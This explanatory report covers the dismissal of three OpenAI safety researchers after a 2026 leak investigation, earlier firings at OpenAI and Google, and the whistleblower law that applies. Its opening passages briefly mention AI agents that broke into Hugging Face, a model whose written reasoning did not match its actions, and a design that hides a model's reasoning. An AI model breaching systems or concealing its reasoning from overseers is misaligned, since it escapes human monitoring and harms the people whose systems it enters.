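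On September 1, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind Astra's better performance would also make the model reveal less of its "thinking". Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say they had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their work on limits across companies. But an investigator could just as easily have seen a motive, since a public outcry might have pushed OpenAI to change the design.

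### Personal phones and Signal chats

OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting. In September the security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

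The team found that some of them had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, reportedly with messages set to disappear. OpenAI suspected them of giving him details of its internal model designs. Greenblatt is best known for his work at Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI had invited to examine how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Some contact with him may therefore have been part of someone's job, though that would not have entitled him to know how Astra worked.

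Signal deletes disappearing messages from both phones after a set time. Security specialists often recommend the feature because someone who steals a phone can't read deleted messages, but it can also be used to hide a leak. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researchers can prove whether they contained secrets, so both sides have to rely on people's memories and any surviving messages.

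An employee asked to unlock her phone may have medical messages, family photographs and conversations with a lawyer or a journalist on it, but refusing looks like an admission of guilt. California law generally stops employers from demanding access to personal messages, but it allows reasonable requests in a misconduct investigation. It isn't publicly known what each of the three agreed to show.

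OpenAI had another reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal reports that weeks before the dismissals, authorities arrested a Saudi engineer employed by OpenAI on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Nobody has suggested that the three researchers were involved.

A leak investigation can easily turn up breaches other than the leak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people knew about the design and 10 of them regularly talked to outside safety groups. Investigators would sensibly start with those 10. If the rules were vague enough that three of them had sent something they arguably shouldn't have, investigators would find three breaches, whether or not any of the 10 had spoken to The Information. Safety researchers who work with outsiders are more exposed to this risk than engineers who never talk to them.

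In the public statements quoted by ABC News and Fortune, OpenAI does not accuse the three dismissed employees of leaking the story to The Information. Investigators can still find a serious breach while looking for something else. But the public doesn't know who leaked the story, and the dismissals don't establish who did.

### The dismissals and the letter of October 8

October 1 is the best-supported date for the dismissals, though reports differ. Free Press Journal gives that date, and the dismissals can't have been later because The Wall Street Journal broke the story the same day. In the letter of October 8, dismissed employees wrote that OpenAI had fired them "last week". Reports differ partly because OpenAI's fullest public statement came on October 9, and some articles from that day present the dismissals as new.

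In a social media post about his dismissal, Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. He said a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

A week later the three addressed a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at the company. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed external safety auditors, to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked for the letter to circulate widely among employees.

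OpenAI responded the next day with an internal memo and a public statement. In the statement, quoted by ABC News, the company said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not disclose the specific reasons.

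The researchers' own accounts of those reasons differ from one another.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. He says OpenAI told him this verbally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting work, had asked IT to end the access, and reported an accidental click within minutes |
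| Mikita Balesni | "Speaking too much to third-party safety organisations", in his words | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Balesni's phrase may be his own summary rather than something OpenAI told him. He has also said he believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, similarly reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety.

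### Agreed, disputed and undisclosed

Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation and that its stated reason concerned information. No one denies that Korbak's job included talking to METR. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang doesn't deny opening an email that wasn't meant for her.

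The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing them "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. Both descriptions could be partly right. A general rule against sharing model designs can be clear even if nobody has decided how much an outside evaluator needs to know. If METR asked why a model's written reasoning didn't match what it had done, an honest answer might touch on the model's design. But this would excuse only what someone told METR for that purpose, not a description of Astra in a private chat with somebody else.

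According to the letter, Balesni was coordinating his work with board members and senior executives, and he understood that senior staff supported it. If so, those people could confirm what they had approved. None of them appears to have done so publicly or to have contradicted him.

Wang's case, by contrast, doesn't involve an outside safety group. She says an executive's emails appeared in her inbox among her own, with nothing to show whose they were, and that IT had not removed the access when she asked. If her account is complete, dismissal was a harsh response to an accident that she reported herself, and other employees will be less willing to report their own mistakes. OpenAI's reference to a pattern suggests that it thinks her account is incomplete, but it hasn't said what is missing or which of the violations it attributes to her.

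OpenAI also hasn't disclosed what information the three allegedly mishandled. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the "architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure", while Free Press Journal refers to model designs, which may be the same material. It is unclear who received the information. Korbak says OpenAI's complaint was about METR, the Journal's reporting suggests the recipient was Greenblatt, and OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. Korbak and colleagues mention another rumour, about sharing a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

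OpenAI has some good reasons to say little publicly. A detailed account could reveal the secrets it wants to protect, invade the privacy of former employees and give them grounds to sue for defamation. But it could still give each of the three a written explanation, which Korbak says he didn't get. An employee can't properly answer an accusation that changes from one conversation to the next, and a written reason would also have protected OpenAI if he has misremembered what it told him.

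### Colleagues, METR and Congress

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals, and what OpenAI told people about them, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang warned current staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three no longer worked at the company, though they may have heard from friends who did. Forlini found that staff were still arguing about the dismissals a week later, so at least some felt able to talk to colleagues, though they might still have stopped answering messages from METR.

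Safety researchers have to judge many times a week whether they may tell an outsider something. If they can be fired for misjudging this and nobody has explained where the limit is, the safest course is to say nothing or ask a lawyer first. An outside evaluator would then get slower and less detailed answers, even though OpenAI had never formally reduced the evaluator's access.

Korbak and his colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. On September 12, Sam Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. There is no public report that OpenAI has withdrawn that promise because of the dismissals. However, METR lost Korbak as its technical contact at the company, and whoever replaced him knew he had been dismissed.

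Representative Greg Casar soon wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and said he would demand transparency from the company. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan also quotes, withheld judgement on the dismissals but thought that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on October 31 twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight exists.

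Their letter can't compel OpenAI to reveal anything. Press coverage up to early December doesn't appear to mention a lawsuit by the three, a published reply from the oversight bodies they wrote to, or a finding by anyone outside the company.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Wang said the three were not the first people to leave OpenAI "under suspicious circumstances". The closest earlier case is Leopold Aschenbrenner's. In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though it wasn't clear what information. Both had worked on safety, and Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive the previous November.

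In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said he sent the memo to some board members after a security incident, and that the human resources department gave him a warning for doing so.

OpenAI's official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a different document, a set of brainstorming notes on safety. He had shared it with three outside researchers about six months earlier, after removing what he thought was confidential. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that when Aschenbrenner asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed only to a line about planning for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can) in 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner said the company had already discussed similar dates in public and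 that staff often asked outside researchers for comments.

According to the same post, he also said OpenAI told him that "the security memo" was why it had dismissed him instead of giving him another warning. The post concluded that, if this was true, OpenAI had retaliated against a whistleblower and HR had admitted it. Its author had seen no denial at the time, but the following month an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised "did not lead to his separation".

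If HR did say this, it may have been counting the memo as a first offence, since employers often forgive one offence and dismiss someone for a second. But the memo told the board about a security problem, and directors can't oversee a company if its staff aren't allowed to warn them. Treating the memo as misconduct would therefore be a reason for concern even if the disciplinary process was routine.

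### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 involved a dispute over her team's paper on large language models. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the team had submitted the paper for approval only a day before it was due, though reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it ignored research on reducing the energy use and biases of such models. Her supporters at Google replied that nearly half of all papers reached reviewers with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

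Gebru told Google that if it didn't meet certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. In the same email, her manager's boss wrote that parts of a message Gebru had sent to an internal mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". In that message, she had told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

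Whether Gebru resigned or was dismissed, Google decided that she would leave that day. She had offered to discuss a leaving date, but the company chose one for her and cited dissenting comments she had made to colleagues as a reason for the hurry. Google could fairly say that a manager shouldn't tell staff to abandon company work, but it can't say that her departure had nothing to do with those comments.

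Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru and had worked on the same paper, publicly objected to Gebru's treatment. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its systems. Axios reported at the time that she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google dismissed her on February 19, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

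Google had grounds to act if Mitchell moved other people's private data outside the company, whatever her purpose. But employees who suspect discrimination need to collect evidence before they lose access to it, and most of it is on the employer's computers. Google didn't publish the details that would show whether she took only what she needed.

Sundar Pichai had promised to examine how Google handled Gebru's exit. The company finished its review in February and announced changes to how it approves sensitive research and handles senior staff departures, but kept the findings private. Staff learned about the changes on the day Google dismissed Mitchell.

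### Google's dismissals after the 2024 sit-ins

On April 16, 2024, Google employees protesting the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government occupied parts of its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. One group sat for hours in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week.

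Google said the protesters had prevented colleagues from working and that everyone it dismissed was "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity". No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the sit-ins, called the dismissals retaliation and said Google had punished some employees who had only watched or spoken to the protesters. Some of the dismissed employees complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces US labour law.

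Nobody disputes that a sit-in took place, and almost any employer would object to protesters occupying an executive's office. But it is unclear whether Google identified the right people. It dismissed 28 employees within about a day, which left little time to hear from each one. Badge records and video may have clearly shown who took part in most cases, but an employee who had only stopped by on the way to lunch needed a chance to say so.

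### The OpenAI executive who opposed erotica

In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let adults use ChatGPT for erotica, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Beiermeister was the vice president who led OpenAI's work on product policy. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

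OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing the executive is unrelated to leaks, research or protest. An employer has to act on a discrimination complaint, and can't excuse an executive because she holds an unpopular view about a product. But it can't publish the complaint without exposing the colleague who made it, so outsiders know only that she objected to the feature and later lost her job. Objecting to risky features was also part of her job, so she would have had a recent disagreement to point to almost whenever OpenAI dismissed her.

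### How the cases compare

The table compares the cases on five points that help distinguish ordinary discipline from retaliation. "None reported" means that press accounts mention none, though there may have been some.

| Case | Timing | Earlier warning | Treatment of similar conduct | Written reasons | Independent review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | A month after the article on Astra | None reported | They say such contact with outsiders was normal | Korbak says his were verbal | None reported |
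| Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | Before the planned release of the feature she opposed | None reported | Not known | Not known | None reported |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | About six months after he shared his notes | Yes, over his memo to the board | He says colleagues often shared such notes | Not known | None reported |
| Sit-in protesters, Google, 2024 | From the next day | Google told protesters to leave | Google had not punished staff who signed a letter in 2018 | Memo to all staff | Complaint to the labour board |
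| Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Eleven weeks after Gebru's exit | Suspended for a month first | Not known | Public statement | None reported |
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | Days after she objected | None reported | Colleagues said late submission was common | Email | Internal only, with findings kept private |

The timing suggests retaliation most strongly in Gebru's case, because Google acted within days of her objection and mentioned one of her messages. In Aschenbrenner's case, the long delay looks odd. If sharing the notes was serious enough for dismissal, OpenAI has to explain why it acted six months later, though it may not have known about them until it began looking for leaks. The sit-in dismissals came fastest, but their speed is weak evidence of motive, since Google would presumably have reacted as quickly to a sit-in about anything else.

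A warning before dismissal tells an employee where the limit is and gives her a chance to change. Employers reasonably skip it for theft or violence. Skipping it is harder to justify when the rule was unclear, as Korbak and colleagues say it was at OpenAI. Google suspended Mitchell for a month before dismissing her, which at least suggests that it investigated first.

The best evidence of retaliation would be how a company treated people who did the same thing without criticising it. The closest to this in any of these cases is the reports from Gebru's colleagues about late papers, which suggest that reviewers applied the two-week rule more strictly to her paper than to most. The reports are less useful for judging Dean's other complaint, about the paper's quality, because her paper could still have been unusually weak even if many others were also late. Google's tolerance of the 2018 letter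 isn't a close comparison for the sit-ins, because a sit-in, unlike signing a letter, can stop people from using an office.

In the case of its three researchers, OpenAI can similarly cite evidence that it tolerates public disagreement about safety. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about the pace of AI development, and there is no report that OpenAI punished anyone for signing. But the three had done far more than sign a petition. A closer comparison would be with other OpenAI researchers who used Signal to talk to people at outside laboratories, perhaps about hiring or a shared paper. If OpenAI knew of such chats and ignored them, its case would be much weaker.

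No outside body has published a finding on the motive in any of these cases. Google reviewed Gebru's departure itself. A labour board complaint can lead to an independent ruling, but only on whether Google broke labour law. A 2019 dispute at Google also went to the board, after the company dismissed several employee activists for alleged breaches of data security.

### When both sides are right

A dismissal can follow a real breach and still be retaliatory, though discussion of these dismissals tends to assume that one side is lying. For example, an engineer might share a document she shouldn't have, for which her manager would normally give her a warning. But he is tired of her because she has spent the spring criticising his project, so he dismisses her. She would have kept her job if she had either followed the rule or kept quiet about the project, so he can truthfully blame the breach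 and she can truthfully blame her criticism. Courts have tests for how much a forbidden motive must contribute to a dismissal before the employer is liable.

Retaliation can also come earlier, in the choice of whom to investigate. Confidentiality rules at AI companies are so broad that many employees probably break one occasionally, by describing a project to a spouse or leaving a file on a personal laptop. A company that searches only its critics' phones will find breaches only among its critics. Each dismissal may then follow policy even though the search was unfair. The public doesn't know how many people OpenAI's security team questioned about the Astra article, or whether it asked anyone outside the safety teams to unlock a phone.

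A dismissal usually involves several people, who may have different motives. A security officer who has never read an employee's criticism can honestly report a breach to an executive who has read all of it. The executive may not know how much the criticism affected her decision to dismiss the employee. When the company says it didn't dismiss someone for speaking out, it may be sincerely describing the security officer's reasons while overlooking the executive's.

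There is also an innocent explanation for why dissenters get into trouble more often than other staff. The researchers most worried about a model have the most reason to seek advice outside the company, copy documents as evidence and send memos to the board, so they would break more rules than their colleagues even if the company enforced the rules fairly. But fair enforcement doesn't make the rules good. If staff can't easily get a second opinion on safety without breaking a rule, the company will end up disciplining many of the people it hired to work on safety.

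### The cases that don't become public

Well-known cases make retaliation for dissent at AI companies look rarer than it is. Gebru, Mitchell, Aschenbrenner and the three OpenAI researchers already had professional reputations. Reporters wanted to talk to them, and they could expect to find other work. A contractor or a junior engineer on a work visa is more likely to leave quietly, sometimes after accepting money in return for silence. Some employees never learn that their criticism was the reason they got a smaller bonus or were laid off.

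Other omissions make retaliation look more common. Objections that a manager accepts are rarely reported, just as they rarely appear in lists of notable whistleblowers. Dismissals are also rarely reported when the critic did something so plainly wrong that he doesn't want to discuss it. Newspapers have little interest in an employee who is dismissed for leaking a product plan and has never criticised anyone.

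A hypothetical company shows why that last omission matters. Over a year, 1,000 of its employees break a confidentiality rule in some minor way, and 50 of them are known critics. If the company dismisses 2% of both critics and non-critics, it dismisses one critic and 19 other people. If it dismisses 20% of the critics and 2% of the others, it dismisses 10 critics and 19 other people. In either case, newspapers would probably report one dismissed critic, or a few at most, and not mention the 19. Unless readers know how many critics and non-critics broke the rule, and what share of each group the company dismissed, they can't tell whether it treated critics more harshly.

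Only the company has those figures, and they could be misleading because critics may have committed more serious breaches. An outside reviewer with access to personnel files could compare how the company treated critics and other staff who committed similar breaches, then publish the result without naming anyone. None of the companies in these cases is known to have allowed such a review.

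## What the law protects

A court can order a company to produce personnel records that journalists never see, so a lawsuit is one of the few ways to find out why a company dismissed a critic. To reach that stage, the employee has to show that a specific law covers both her and what she did. The United States has dozens of narrow whistleblower laws but no general one for private companies, so a report that one law protects may fall outside the others.

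### Proving retaliation

Most American retaliation claims go through the same steps. In an invented example, an engineer at a large AI company in California tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons. On March 2 she emails the head of safety to say that the company has skipped a test its published safety rules require. On March 20 the company dismisses her, saying she copied a test report onto her personal laptop, which is true.

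She first has to show that her email was a protected act. California law protects employees who tell a manager or the government about something they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53, a state law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow the safety rules they publish, so skipping the test may have been illegal. Even if it was legal, she can still win if she reasonably believed otherwise. If she had sent the same email to a friend at an outside safety group, her claim would probably have failed at this step.

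She must also show that her employer penalized her. Her dismissal counts, but a poor review would count only if she could show that it harmed her pay or prospects.

She then has to connect her email to her dismissal. She has to show that someone involved in the dismissal knew about the email, and the 18-day gap between the two suggests a link but doesn't prove one. Her case is much stronger if the head of safety forwarded the email to a vice president with the comment "she's becoming a problem", and the vice president then approved the dismissal.

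The company now says it dismissed her for copying files to the laptop, which did break its rules. She can answer that this is a pretext, meaning that it isn't the real reason or isn't the only one. Her lawyers ask for the records of everyone else who copied files that year. If nine other engineers did so and each got a warning, the company would have difficulty explaining why it dismissed her. If it dismissed seven of the nine, her case is weak.

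The result can also depend on who has to prove what. Suppose a jury decides that her email played some part, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her over the laptop anyway. Under the federal law on workplace discrimination, an employee claiming retaliation must prove that she would otherwise have kept her job, so she would lose. California's whistleblower law only requires her to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A 60% chance falls short of that, so she would win. This difference will decide many disputes in which the employee broke a rule and had also annoyed her manager.

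### Acting together over working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It covers two colleagues who compare salaries in a chat channel, and an employee who tries to get others to join a complaint. It usually doesn't cover an engineer who complains only on her own behalf.

The Act applies to most private-sector employees in the United States but excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is someone who uses her own judgement to hire, discipline, reward or direct other staff for the employer, or whose recommendations on these matters strongly influence the employer's decisions. Congress excluded supervisors in 1947, months after the Supreme Court let foremen at a car maker form a union. Congress reasoned that an employer is entitled to the loyalty of the people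 who manage its workforce. At an AI company this can leave the people who know most unprotected, because senior researchers often run small teams. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell both managed people at Google, so the Act probably wouldn't have helped either of them.

An employee can't sue under the Act. She has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), whose general counsel decides whether to prosecute. The general counsel must show that the protected activity was at least part of the employer's motive, and the employer can then show that it would have done the same without that activity, as Taft's *The NLRB Limits Employers' Ability To Control Employees' Offensive Speech* explains. The employer only has to show that this is more likely than not, so the invented company, with its 60% chance, would win here.

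An employee of Vermont Information Processing, which makes software for the drinks industry, created a spreadsheet where colleagues could share their salaries. Within 90 minutes of discovering it, managers had disabled his account, fired him and taken the spreadsheet down, according to a case summary by the NLRB (2026). The company's explanations kept changing. In May 2026 a federal appeals court rejected them and upheld an order to reinstate him.

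The company also dismissed three colleagues who had complained in chat about his dismissal and other matters, and they lost in the same court. The judges accepted that discussing the dismissal was an extension of the group's work on the spreadsheet. But the Board had also relied on chats about "workplace conditions" in general. Its complaint had not mentioned these, and the court thought the phrase could cover anything, even the cafeteria menu. The three therefore lost because of an omission from the complaint, which employees don't write.

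Employers also win some cases on the facts. Bloomberg Law's *New Labor Board Backs Hospital Firing Despite Protected Activity* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Board found a New York hospital would have dismissed a radiology technician even if she had not helped to organise a union. The Board reversed a judge who had thought the hospital's reasons were a pretext.

### Why a danger to the public may not count

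The Act exists to help people improve their lot as employees, so it may not protect staff who act together for somebody else's benefit. In a 2004 case, nurses at a nursing home called a state hotline about dangerous heat in the building. The Board held that the Act did not protect them because they were worried about the residents and not about their own working conditions.

By that reasoning, fifty researchers who sign a letter saying that a model could help terrorists may have no protection, but they would if they complained about working 16-hour days to finish the safety tests. Staff can sometimes honestly connect the two subjects, since people who are rushed will test badly. But a letter that mentions overwork once, in its last line, is unlikely to persuade the Board that it was about working conditions.

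Attacking the product in public is even riskier. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled against television technicians who had handed out leaflets criticising their station's programmes during a dispute over their union contract. The leaflets didn't mention the dispute, and the court treated them as disloyalty.

But how a company disciplines its staff is a working condition. Employees who aren't supervisors and who argue on Slack that OpenAI was wrong to dismiss its three safety researchers in 2026 may therefore have more protection than the researchers had when they raised their concerns.

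### Rules for company email and chat

Employees have few rights to use an employer's systems for these conversations. From 2014 the Board presumed that staff with access to work email could use it outside working time to discuss their employment conditions, but it dropped that presumption in *Caesars Entertainment* in 2019. Employers may now restrict email and other IT systems to work-related use if they don't discriminate against union or other protected messages, according to the NLRB's *Board Restores Employers’ Right to Restrict Use of Email*. The one exception is workplaces where company email is the only reasonable way for colleagues to reach each other during breaks.

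That exception might help remote staff such as xAI's annotators, who relied on Slack and may never have had each other's phone numbers, but most office workers could not use it. The ban on discrimination matters more in practice, because a company that lets staff chat about dogs and football will have trouble explaining why they can't discuss pay in the same place.

The 2019 rule still seems to be in force. Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reports that the Board applied "a 2019 ruling", apparently *Caesars*, to uphold a Tesla rule restricting the use of its technology at a New York plant where employees were organising. The NLRB's docket, *Tesla, Inc*, dates the decision to October 28, 2026. The union's side had waited more than three and a half years for it.

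The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) judges rules about what staff may say under the test it adopted in *Stericycle* in 2023. The general counsel must first prove that a rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their rights. The Board then presumes that the rule is unlawful. According to the NLRB's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules*, the employer can rebut that presumption by proving that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest that a narrower rule couldn't serve.

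Meta's instruction not to criticise colleagues or board members shows how the test works. An employee could easily read it as forbidding a post that blames an executive for low pay, so the general counsel would have a good argument that it chills protected speech. Meta would say it wants a respectful workplace. The Board would ask why a ban on insults and threats wouldn't be enough, which Meta would find hard to answer. In March 2026 an NLRB judge ruled against the engineering company Honeywell over a similarly broad rule, which barred staff from disparaging the company or disclosing confidential information (Brill, 2026, *Honeywell Can't Restrict Workers' Speech, NLRB Judge Says*).

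*Stericycle* may not last. The Board's members are political appointees, and its case law tends to change when a new president takes office. For most of 2025 it had too few members to decide cases. It regained a quorum in January 2026 and later gained a third Republican member. On August 26 its general counsel, Crystal Carey, asked it to overturn a list of earlier decisions, including *Stericycle*. The list also includes a 2023 ruling that employers may not offer severance agreements whose confidentiality or non-disparagement terms make employees broadly give up their rights under the Act (Baisden, Primm and Veneman, 2026, *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent*). Carey is using the Honeywell case to challenge *Stericycle*, and SHRM reports that regional offices must keep applying existing law in the meantime. There is no report that the Board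 had overturned either ruling by early December.

In September 2026, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) dropped a set of tests that gave employees some leeway for outbursts during protected activity. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* called this the new majority's first reversal of precedent. The change gives employers more room to punish threatening or abusive conduct, according to a law firm's analysis in WisBusiness' *NLRB decision gives employers more leeway on disciplining worker misconduct* (2026). The Board seems to have returned to its 2020 approach. Under that approach, an employee punished for swearing at a vice president in a thread about pay would lose if the company could show that it would have punished anyone for the same language.

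### Google's dismissals in 2019

The best-known test of these rules at a technology company began in November 2019, when Google dismissed four employees, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. All had been active in protests, including a petition against working for the US border agency. Google said they had broken its data security rules by searching for and sharing information they didn't need for their jobs. In December it dismissed a fifth, the security engineer Kathryn Spiers. She had written a browser notice telling colleagues that they had a right to take part in protected concerted activity. The notice appeared when they visited the website of IRI Consultants, a firm Google had hired that was known for helping employers resist unions.

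In December 2020 the NLRB's lawyers issued a complaint alleging that Google had spied on employees who were organising, questioned them about it, and unlawfully dismissed Berland and Spiers. A complaint is an accusation, like a criminal charge, and Google denied breaking the law.

Both sides had a reasonable argument about Google's motive. Opposing a consultancy that fights unions is very clearly protected, and Google knew what the two were doing. But Berland had looked at other employees' calendars and Spiers had used a security tool to send her message, which Google called an abuse of trusted access. In response, the complaint included a claim that the calendar rule itself was unlawful.

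The 2020 complaint left out Duke, Rivers and Waldman, whose activism had centred on the border agency. After the change of president in 2021, the National Labor Relations Board's lawyers decided that the three dismissals were arguably illegal too. The facts hadn't changed, so whether a protest about a customer counts as a protest about working conditions seems to depend partly on who the board's general counsel is.

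A judge in the case ordered Google to hand over documents about Project Vivian, an internal effort that a Google lawyer had described as convincing employees that "unions suck". The description is evidence of hostility to unions, but it doesn't prove why Google dismissed these five people. Berland reached a private settlement in 2021. No published ruling appears to have settled whether any of the dismissals was illegal.

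### California's SB 53

SB 53 is the first American state law written largely for frontier AI companies, and it covers some of what labour law does not. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The Act's whistleblower section covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the Act, or "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or enforce a contract that would prevent them from doing so.

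A danger counts as a catastrophic risk only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A researcher who thinks a chatbot's medical advice will kill 30 people is not reporting a catastrophic risk. A researcher who expects a model to help criminals steal small sums from a million pensioners may not be either, because those thefts may not form one incident.

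Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments also limited who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted. An engineer who builds the model, or a recruiter who reads an alarming thread, may not qualify.

The title of Winshell's article is slightly overstated, because California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report a suspected breach of the law. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published safety framework or to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The general law therefore protects the recruiter if she reports either of those violations, but not if she reports a danger that breaks no rule. This also gives a company a reason to publish a vague framework, because the fewer definite promises it makes, the fewer violations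 its staff can report.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who made the report every month, and inform officers and directors of reports and responses at least once a quarter. An employee who sues benefits from California's easier test of causation. She can also ask a judge for an early order to stop the retaliation, and recover her legal fees if she wins.

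The Act has been in force since January 1, 2026. So far, no public report describes a lawsuit under its whistleblower section. That could mean companies are behaving well, few staff qualify, or cases are still confidential. From 2027 the attorney general must publish yearly figures on reports from covered employees, which should make it a little easier to tell why.

### Reports to the securities regulator

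A safety problem can also fall under securities law. If a company tells investors that it tests every model before release, an employee who knows that it doesn't may have evidence of fraud.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to its staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without permission from the company's lawyers. The SEC knew of nobody the warning had silenced. Wording alone can therefore break the rule, so it can cover clauses that deter people without ever being enforced. The rule also applies to private companies. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's old agreements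 had broken it, and no penalty has become public.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects staff at listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that employees suing under the act don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the employer's action against them. Google, Meta and Microsoft employees have long had this protection, and Anthropic's have it now that the company's shares are trading. A separate law, the Dodd-Frank Act, allows double back pay, but only for people who went to the SEC, not just to a manager, before the employer punished them.

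An employee may need to show someone secret documents, whichever law she relies on. A 2016 federal law lets her disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability, if she does so solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect disclosures to reporters or disclosures about dangers that are legal.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, which since August 2026 have included the AI Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. They can report through an internal channel, which companies with 50 or more workers must have, or directly to a public authority. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

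Two features make the directive stronger than most American law. Once a worker shows that she made a report and suffered for it, the employer must prove it had another justification. She can also go public if the authorities failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The directive still requires a breach, but this includes conduct that follows the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach. Courts have not yet ruled on how far this extends.

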